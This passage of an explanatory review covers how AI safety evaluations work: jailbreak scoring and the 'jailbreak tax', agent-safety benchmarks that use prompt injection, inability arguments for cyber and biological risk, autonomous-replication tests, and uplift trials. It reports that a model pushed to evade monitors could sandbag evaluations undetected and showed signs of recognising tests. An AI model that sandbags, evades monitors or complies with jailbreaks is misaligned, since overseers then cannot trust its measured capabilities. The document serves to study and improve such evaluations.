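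Such errors can reverse a ranking of models. In one comparison, a judge that applied fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the answers, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

A secret string largely avoids this last problem, since a match leaves little to argue about. It does nothing about unequal numbers of tries.

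### Successful attacks with useless answers

A jailbroken model may agree to help but give a poor answer. In 2024, Souly and colleagues published StrongREJECT, a test meant to detect this by scoring the quality of the answer as well as whether the model refused. They also found that jailbreaks lowered models' scores on ordinary exam questions.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss more rigorously. Few people can judge whether bomb-making instructions are any good, and nobody should test them, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics. They did this by instructing the models to refuse, training them to refuse, or rewording school problems to be about counting bombs. Then they jailbroke the models and marked the answers.

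The *jailbreak tax* is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses after a jailbreak. If a model originally solves 90% of the problems and gets 45% of its answers right after a jailbreak, the tax is 50%. The calculation excludes refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that an attack obtains.

The largest tax was 92%. Attacks that repeatedly rewrote the request had an especially high tax, while an attack that showed the model many examples of compliance had a low one. The tax differed even between attacks that got past the refusals about equally often, so you can't tell from the success rate alone which of them would help a criminal. The attacks with a low tax matter most for safety, because a sensible attacker would choose one.

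Word problems are also a proxy. Nikolić and colleagues chose them because the answers are easy to mark, but a rewritten request may damage a long calculation more than it damages a set of instructions. They note that AgentHarm, an earlier test of agents, found little loss of ability, though it tried only one jailbreak.

### Four agent-safety tests that don't agree

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited four tests by running them on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. InjecAgent and AgentDojo use prompt injection. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what other agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe.

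The clearest fault was in R-Judge's main score, F1, which combines *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, with *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model finds. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would have a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe records would fix this, because the program would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

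The tests also ranked models differently. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed three of the tests. On R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe, the worst result. Wang and colleagues don't consider this a fault in either test, because the two tests measure different behaviour. The disagreement is a problem for developers who use a single score to decide which model is safest.

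Another weakness of AgentHarm is that it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model that tries to commit fraud and gets stuck can score as well as a model that refuses. Lack of ability doesn't explain every good score, because Mistral Nemo did even worse than Llama 3.1 8B on a test of scientific knowledge and still scored poorly on AgentHarm. But if a developer later gives an incompetent model better tools, the model may lose its good safety score.

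The audit did find one sign that a score carries over. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist jailbreaks in a separate test built from StrongREJECT's requests, with a correlation of 0.72 after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. With only 19 models, the plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so some agreement was expected, and neither measures harm to anyone outside the test.

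## How dangerous-capability evaluations choose tasks and draw conclusions

A model that refuses to commit fraud in a test may still be able to commit it for someone who gets past the refusal. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore try to measure what a model can do, even if it would normally refuse. If a model does badly on them, its developer can argue that it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an *inability argument*.

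An inability argument is one way to make a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI developers now make them too, and much of the evidence they use comes from results on proxy objectives.

### An inability argument, written out

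*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It divides the main claim, that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, into smaller claims that are specific enough for a test result to support. The template is a proof of concept and wasn't applied to a particular model. It is useful mainly because it makes explicit the assumptions that developers usually leave unstated.

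The template separates familiar kinds of cyberattack from new kinds that AI might make possible. Developers can list the familiar attacks and test for them, but they can't write tests for attacks nobody has imagined, so proxy tasks support only the claim about familiar attacks. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release, with plans to revise the safety case and withdraw the model if necessary. They acknowledge that harm could spread before the developer notices, and that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product. A developer also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

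For those attacks, a threat model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI doesn't make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", a more skilled type of attacker.

Developers can't test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues tell them to test at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere.

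The developer then chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues define these as concrete tasks that are feasible to test and on which performance correlates with the broader ability. They use two sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, one for discovering flaws and one for exploiting them. A discovery puzzle might require the model to identify the file that contains a flaw, then the flawed lines of code.

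Each set also needs a threshold, the score at which the developer would start to worry. In the example, it is the score an apprentice would get with nothing but web search. The best way to find that score is to test real people, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals would. The threshold would then be too low, and a harmless model may cross it. If the volunteers are unusually skilled, the threshold will be too high and a dangerous model may stay below it.

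At this point the developer replaces the claim "this model can't help a beginner find flaws in infrastructure" with "this model scored below an apprentice on these puzzles". The replacement is justified only if the puzzles represent real conditions well enough, and that requires separate evidence. For that evidence, Goemans and colleagues suggest experiments, expert opinion and tests of whether people can predict how results will carry over to new conditions. They also warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on, and recommend that outsiders check the selection.

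### Finding the steps that hold attackers back

Goemans and colleagues took their threat models mainly from earlier research and advice from AISI. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts from records of attackers' behaviour. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents, and chose seven typical attacks. These include phishing (sending deceptive messages), malicious software and the use of *zero-day* flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They favoured attacks that are common, severe and likely to become easier with AI.

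They divided each attack into seven stages, from researching the target to carrying out the attacker's goal, and looked for *bottlenecks*, the stages that took attackers the most time, money or skill. They used detailed timelines of real breaches and asked experts to estimate how much of these resources each stage took, relative to the others, in historical cases.

Rodriguez and colleagues focus on cost because they think the main danger is that AI will make expensive stages of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day flaw can take an expert months, which keeps most criminals from trying. If a model could do it in an afternoon, far more people could carry out the attack. Speeding up a stage that is already cheap matters much less. In the online retailer example, an evaluator would learn little from testing whether a model can write a convincing email to an employee if any thief can already write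 one. Testing whether it can move through the network unnoticed would be more informative.

The researchers chose 50 unpublished puzzles from Pattern Labs (now Irregular) that related to the bottlenecks, and gave them to Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 11: both trivial puzzles, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that the model couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities.

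Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, but its uneven results show why it is risky to test only the attacks that seem easiest. It solved 40% of puzzles about staying hidden and 30% about developing malicious software, but only 11% about gathering information and 6% about exploiting flaws. A developer who tested only exploitation would have tested the model where it was weakest. The model also solved a hard puzzle while failing half the easy ones, so human experts may be wrong about which attacks are easiest for a model. Each percentage comes from only a few puzzles, so the exact gaps between them are unreliable.

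In their framework, Rodriguez and colleagues want evaluators to measure how much time and effort a model saves at each bottleneck, compared with people working without it, but their main published results are the shares of flags captured. A captured flag may show that a model can complete a stage, but it doesn't show that using the model costs less than hiring someone.

### Why a failure and a pass support different conclusions

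An inability argument starts from the fact that an attacker must complete every necessary step of an attack. If any model that can complete one of those steps can also solve a certain puzzle, then a model that can't solve the puzzle can't carry out the attack. The puzzle can be much easier than the attack, and failure on an easier puzzle is more convincing evidence of inability. For example, if a model can't find a textbook flaw in fifty lines of code, evaluators can doubt its ability to attack a power station without simulating one.

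The argument fails if the attacker can avoid the step. A thief who can't find a flaw in the retailer's web shop might buy an employee's stolen password instead. The attacker may also do the difficult step without the model and use it for the rest. A model that can't exploit flaws could still help a skilled criminal choose targets or write deceptive emails, so its failure alone doesn't show that the two would fail together. Experiments in which people work with the model can detect this kind of help, but Goemans and colleagues describe them as expensive and methodologically difficult.

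The argument also fails if a capable model can fail the puzzle, for example because of a broken tool.

A pass supports a much weaker conclusion about harm than a failure does, because the test leaves out the attack's other steps and usually any defenders. A developer whose model passes has lost one reason to believe that the model is safe, but hasn't learned how likely harm is. Developers usually then run harder tests or argue that safeguards will prevent misuse.

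AISI used the same design outside cybersecurity in RepliBench, a benchmark for *autonomous replication* (a model making working copies of itself without human help). Testing the whole process on the open internet would be reckless, so RepliBench splits it into component tasks. For example, a model that spread by itself would need to obtain computers to run on, get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and start the copy. If every component is necessary, reliable failure at any one of them is enough to argue that the model can't replicate.

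Passing every component separately would not show that the model can replicate, because it might fail to combine them, just as a model that does well on separate puzzles can fail in a cyber range. A component can also stop being necessary. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the model no longer has to steal them, so its inability to do so is no longer reassuring.

### When a model does worse than it could

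A failed test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the evaluators elicited its best performance. According to Goemans and colleagues, they might not have done so because they put too little effort into elicitation or because the model underperformed on purpose.

The effort evaluators should make depends on the threat model. A limited effort may be enough if the attacker is a beginner, but if the attacker is a foreign intelligence service, evaluators should use the best methods available. They should give the model tools and good agent software, and *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to continue until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little improvement.

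Rodriguez and colleagues fell well short of this standard. They sensibly ran Gemini with two different agent programs, but allowed it only 30 commands per puzzle. By comparison, even GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy network took more than five hours. Many of Gemini's failures came from simple typing errors in commands or from trying minor variations of the same idea. Better tools might have prevented the typing errors, so the 39 unsolved puzzles are weak evidence about what a patient attacker could have got from the model.

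Evaluators who run a task too few times can also miss an ability, because a model that usually fails the task may still succeed for an attacker who keeps trying.

Even careful evaluators can't reproduce everything an attacker might have. A government could train the model on a secret collection of software flaws, and people may invent better agent software after the model's release. Goemans and colleagues sensibly recommend setting thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin, but nobody can say in advance how large the margin should be, because it has to cover future improvements.

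Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the leading models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming. Developers can no longer assume this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. This result doesn't show that the model sandbags in ordinary tests.

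*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises OpenAI findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz worries about sandbagging partly because scores on some biological tests fell slightly. A small fall could have many causes, so the scores alone can't show whether the model was deliberately holding back.

Evaluators can check whether a model is hiding an ability by fine-tuning it on successful solutions. Goemans and colleagues argue that it would be hard for a model to keep hiding an ability during this training, unless its capabilities had suddenly jumped. Evaluators can look for such jumps by comparing the model with earlier models in the same family. But fine-tuning can fail if the example solutions are poor, or if what the model learns from them doesn't carry over to new tasks.

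Sandbagging threatens the conclusion that a model is incapable much more than the conclusion that it is dangerous, because a model can pretend that it can't find a flaw but can't produce a working attack beyond its ability.

### Where developers set their thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the capability thresholds for cyberattacks that developers publish in their safety frameworks. The developers differ over which attackers matter. Amazon considers someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, while Microsoft's highest level covers both low-skilled people and well-resourced experts. Most of the thresholds have no numbers, but one criterion from Magic, a smaller AI company, is that the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find zero-day flaws or break into critical infrastructure.

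Meta's framework starts with an outcome, such as a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date software and good security. It then names the ability that would make this outcome possible, in this case reliably solving complex capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at the level of a professional. Solving CTF challenges is thus a proxy for compromising a whole company. This criterion is a reasonable warning sign, but a model could meet it and still be unable to break into such a company, especially one with staff looking for intruders.

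Jackson and colleagues object to undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", which let a developer decide after the test whether the model has crossed the threshold. They also object that many developers compare a new model with earlier AI models, rather than with what people could do without AI. Each model might then be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would cross the threshold even if the total increase were large.

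### How OpenAI arrived at "Critical"

OpenAI's recent models have reached both cyber levels in its framework, High and Critical, so the company's decisions show how a developer's argument changes as scores rise.

GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI said it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level of cybersecurity capability. It still concluded in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* that GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but below that level. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published the following month, describes the first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level.

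A model reaches Critical if it can, without human intervention, find zero-day flaws and develop working attacks on them in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. OpenAI restricted the model's network access, increased monitoring and paused internal work that did not meet its new security requirements. It had not yet shown that the model met either condition for Critical, but it acted because it could no longer argue that the model met neither. This is a sensible rule when waiting for proof could be dangerous.

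By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, which includes the model's perfect score on ExploitBench and its results on a version rebuilt from newer flaws. That version contains 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating far less text. It also discovered two zero-day flaws during the test and used them in an attack.

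The model's two discoveries of unknown flaws are better evidence than its benchmark score. The test was meant to measure attacks on known flaws as a proxy for the more dangerous ability to find unknown ones, which the model demonstrated directly. Experts then tested it on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and it found unknown flaws and developed working attacks in both.

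This evidence mainly supports the first condition. It comes from real software, so it doesn't depend on a puzzle resembling the real thing. But a browser and an operating system fall short of "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes the assessments as "expert-led" without explaining how much the experts guided the model. OpenAI had to extrapolate, and it chose the more cautious conclusion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The card describes them as the most capable models OpenAI has released for cybersecurity tasks. If that is right, the evidence about GPT-6 Astra also supports the newer models' rating, but only indirectly.

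Two weeks later, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded on Zero Energy, which is more direct evidence about the model. The result is relevant to the second condition because the model received only an objective, but it does not establish that condition because no security staff were defending the network.

A Critical rating is a claim about ability, and OpenAI doesn't treat it as a forecast of harm. The company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing the rating, saying its safeguards reduced the risk enough. From then on, OpenAI's case for release depended on how well the safeguards worked rather than on low scores on cyber tests.

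### From scores to probabilities

Risk modellers try to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, which a model's High or Critical rating doesn't show. They give each step of the attack a probability. Suppose a thief who wants the retailer's customer database has to obtain an employee's password, enter the network, find the database and copy it without being stopped. The probabilities below are invented, and the last column is the product of the other four.

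| Case | Obtain a password | Enter the network | Find the database | Copy it unstopped | Whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.036 |
| AI perfects the second step | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.045 |
| AI improves the last step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The theft initially succeeds 3.6% of the time. An AI system that made entry, the second step, certain would raise this only to 4.5%, while one that raised the last step's chance of success from 10% to 50% would raise it to 18%. Making a step certain multiplies the overall chance by one divided by that step's original chance, so improving entry can raise the overall chance by at most a quarter, whereas improving the last step can raise it tenfold. This is the mathematical reason for testing bottlenecks. A rise from 80% to 100% on a benchmark may look impressive but make little difference to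 the risk.

Even a small chance of success per target can be serious if AI makes attacks easy to repeat. A gang that tried 100 similar retailers, with an independent 3.6% chance at each, would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the models of early 2025 mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. A test that scores one attack on one target doesn't measure that kind of help.

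Multiplying the four chances is correct if each one is the chance of completing a step after completing all the earlier ones. Evaluators usually measure the steps separately, so multiplying their results assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Real steps often aren't independent. For example, a retailer with a badly protected network may also have nobody watching for theft, which makes every step easier.

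Jackson and colleagues propose representing such connections with *Bayesian networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which variables influence which others. Each variable has probabilities that depend on the variables with arrows leading to it. Modellers choose the variables and draw the arrows. They then fill in the probabilities from tests, records of attacks and expert opinion, and check the network's accuracy. When new evidence arrives, software updates the probabilities throughout the network.

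Suppose half of all retailers have weak defences and half have strong ones. Against weak defences, the thief completes the first three steps 60% of the time and the last step 18% of the time. Against strong ones, the figures are 12% and 2%. The averages are 36% and 10%, as in the table's first row, but the overall chance of success is about 5.5%, compared with 3.6% if you multiply the averages. It is higher because a thief who reaches the database is probably facing a retailer with weak defences (the chance is 83%) and so is more likely than average to finish. Dependence between steps can also lower the risk, for example if a clumsy entry alerts the defenders.

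Jackson and colleagues illustrate their method with phishing but don't propose a final threshold. They expect the first useful networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions. They cite, as a demonstration of the approach, a 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. That study used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to build quantitative models of cyber risk from AI misuse.

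The main objection is that many of the numbers would be experts' guesses, and multiplying guesses can produce a figure that looks more certain than it is. Goemans and colleagues stated their threshold in words for this reason. They wrote that linking test scores to a numerical limit would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach", but that future safety cases could assign a probability to each claim.

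Jackson and colleagues' case for numbers partly answers this objection. Thresholds in words also depend on judgement, and a reader can't tell how unsure the developer was about whether an increase in risk was "meaningful". In a network, modellers can weight each expert's estimate by the expert's confidence, as though the estimate came from a certain number of observed cases. If an expert gives the last step a 10% chance of success, with a weight of 20 cases, the estimate counts as two successes in 20. If testers then observe 24 successes in 80 real attempts, the combined estimate becomes 26 in 100, and the expert's guess has much less influence.

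That correction requires data, and there may never be 80 cases of the worst attacks. If experts can say only that the last step's chance is between 0.02 and 0.3, the chance of the whole theft in the simple chain is between 0.7% and 10.8%. Publishing 3.6% by itself would be false precision. But throughout that range, an improvement at the last step could still raise the risk most. An evaluator can therefore use the risk model to choose what to test, even when the final probability is too uncertain to determine whether a developer should release an AI system.

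## Biology: harmless stand-ins for a harm that cannot be tested

Evaluators of cyber capabilities can sometimes test the dangerous ability itself. Finding an unknown flaw in a real browser harms nobody if the finder keeps it private, so OpenAI could have GPT-6 Astra do that. Evaluators can't run a similar test for biological weapons, because even an experiment that stopped just short of making a weapon would teach its participants most of what they needed. They have to stop well before that point and argue about how close the tested abilities are to causing real harm.

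They mostly use exams, troubleshooting questions, written plans and harmless laboratory work, in roughly that order from furthest from the harm to nearest.

### Exams, troubleshooting questions and plans

Multiple-choice exams, such as the widely used Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), test whether a model knows facts that might help someone make a weapon. They are cheap and easy to mark, but they don't test whether someone could use those facts. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), which relies partly on the biology section of WMDP, uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark scores rather than in what people can do. It warns that claims about human capability or biological risk need evidence from outside the study.

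Troubleshooting questions come closer to practical work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. Epoch AI explains that the test's questions concern problems in complex laboratory procedures, and often include images and depend on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people usually pick up by doing the work. The answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

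AI models soon did much better. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the experts in early 2025. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, lists a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

Experts who do this work for a living get most of the test's questions wrong, so a model's low score can't support an inability argument. A high score does show that a model can give good advice in response to a precise question. But experts wrote these questions, and a novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful answer.

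Planning exercises bring human participants back into the test. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

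Vaccaro and colleagues collected the results of such trials and expressed each as an *uplift ratio*, the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

| Trial | Uplift ratio | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, attack plans by 15 teams | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, research tasks by 100 people | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.1 | Yes |
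| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later trial | 1.5 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.7 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 | Yes |

These ratios can vary a lot between trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet seemed to double people's scores in one trial and had no clear effect in the next. With groups as small as Anthropic's, a few unusually good or bad plans could cause that difference.

Amazon ran a larger and more careful version. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. For the biological part, the researchers recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college-level course but hadn't completed a biology degree. Some participants planned with a search engine, some with a model, and some without the model on the first day before revising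 their plan with it on the second. Experts who didn't know which group a plan came from graded its accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement only for radiological attacks. Yet graders sometimes rated instructions in plans written with the model as highly as an expert teacher's. A model can evidently produce expert-level text without improving people's plans measurably more than a search engine would, so graders who looked only at the text would have overestimated the uplift.

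Nobody carries out these plans, so the grades depend on experts' opinions of what would work. Researchers have to put novices in a laboratory to find out whether they can physically follow a plan.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Earlier laboratory studies had at most ten participants or were brief. Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and offered them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

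The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

The participants worked on five benign tasks that together imitated the work of producing a virus. They received goals and safety training but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose their own materials. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

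The preregistered main measure was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

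Other measures favoured the AI group. On a cell-growing task, 68.8% of its members succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also finished the task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This breakdown is useful because the main result depends on only the nine participants who finished.

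Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight because they added it after low completion rates had weakened the planned one. Still, the evidence as a whole fits a modest benefit better than either no benefit or a large one.

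The laboratory work was still a proxy. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one continuous project. Some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Hong and colleagues therefore decline to conclude that anyone who finished could have done a complete project alone.

### Why the exams and the laboratory disagree

AI helped novices far more in a study done entirely on computers. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts who had only the internet.

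The lowest plausible ratio in Zhang and colleagues' study is slightly above the highest plausible ratio in Active Site's trial. This comparison is rough because the studies measured different things, but the gap between their results is too large to ignore.

One explanation is that exams overstate the risk because they leave out the user. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full ability even on computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Heavier users of AI did no better on the cell-growing task than lighter ones. The AI group and the comparison group both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows a movement more clearly than text does.

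Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) show in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, that bad advice contributed to participants' failures, along with a lack of hands-on skill. They examined one task in which participants had to choose materials from a list before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main barrier.

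Many of the 56 had requested several items, only some of which were right. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 used the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, roughly double the 21% that the original count implied. People who chose correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. The reanalysis covers only the AI group, so it is a better explanation of why people failed than of why the two groups did about equally well.

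The SecureBio and RAND researchers also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is the best reason to think the trial's result is out of date. Active Site finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time newer models had already appeared. But a test of advice can't show how much better novices would do with a newer model, so someone would have to repeat the trial to find out.

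The trial was also too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A non-significant result therefore can't show that AI has no effect.

The trial can rule out a very large effect. Its confidence interval excludes a fivefold uplift for these novices and these models, and Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be able to detect. Whether a smaller effect would be safe depends on how laboratory success relates to real attacks, which nobody has measured. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute thought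 that a future trial showing a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But forecasters also greatly overestimated how many participants would complete the trial's central tasks, predicting 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group.

### Whether novices are the right people to test

There are so many novices that if AI made even a small share of them capable of an attack, the number of possible attackers could grow enormously. But a novice has to get through every step, whereas someone with training may need help with only one. A trial of novices could therefore miss an effect that is already large for biologists.

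Some biosecurity researchers think that safety assessments rely too much on novices' lack of skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that basic laboratory skills are enough for the simplest kinds of misuse. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) points to a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. This one case shows that determination can make up for inexperience, but not how often people like him fail.

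Active Site's results give some support to this argument. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But very few completed the whole sequence, and paid volunteers working fixed hours aren't a good guide to what an obsessive person would do in a year.

Anthropic's recent trials involve more experienced people. *RSP Evaluations* reports that participants in a virology trial who wrote protocols with Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model seems to have helped more, but nobody produced a complete protocol, and a protocol with four critical errors would still fail.

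*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the newest results, which are for Claude Mythos 5.2. The exercise gave participants 16 hours and had two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. The highest-rated report came from a team of specialists in such viruses, but no report in this series of exercises has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished in time without the model.

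Those are opinions about what would have happened without the model, and Active Site's trial is a reason to be wary of such opinions. As the weeks passed, its internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced. A feasibility score of 3 out of 10 is also an expert's judgement, but it is less likely to reflect enthusiasm. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were new and which details mattered.

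Anthropic uses two biological thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the lower threshold, though it describes this judgement as somewhat uncertain. It judges that neither Mythos 5.1 nor Mythos 5.2 has crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision about Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody has said what score would have changed it.

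The lower-threshold decision does not necessarily conflict with Active Site's result, because the models are more than a year apart and a developer can add safeguards without waiting for a laboratory trial.

OpenAI is testing how much biology a model can do without human help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes an exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to do simulated laboratory work, with three benign organisms as stand-ins. In another, models predicted which hypotheses an experiment would support. Their predictions were checked against 21 unpublished academic results, so no model could have remembered the answers. A simulated laboratory is a more doubtful proxy because it leaves out most of the physical work that Active Site built its trial to include.

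### Checking that a proxy resembles the harm

Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to become a standard part of safety testing. AI companies already promise to track whether their models help people cause harm, but they use different tasks, participants and scoring, so outsiders can't compare the results. The standard would require at least three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. Developers would report the results for all three, including the uncertainty in each, in the documents they publish about each model.

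Evaluators need the AI-only condition to tell whether people contributed anything, because comparing people with and without AI doesn't show this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices did about four times better with AI than without it, but on many of the tasks they would have done better still by submitting the model's own answers.

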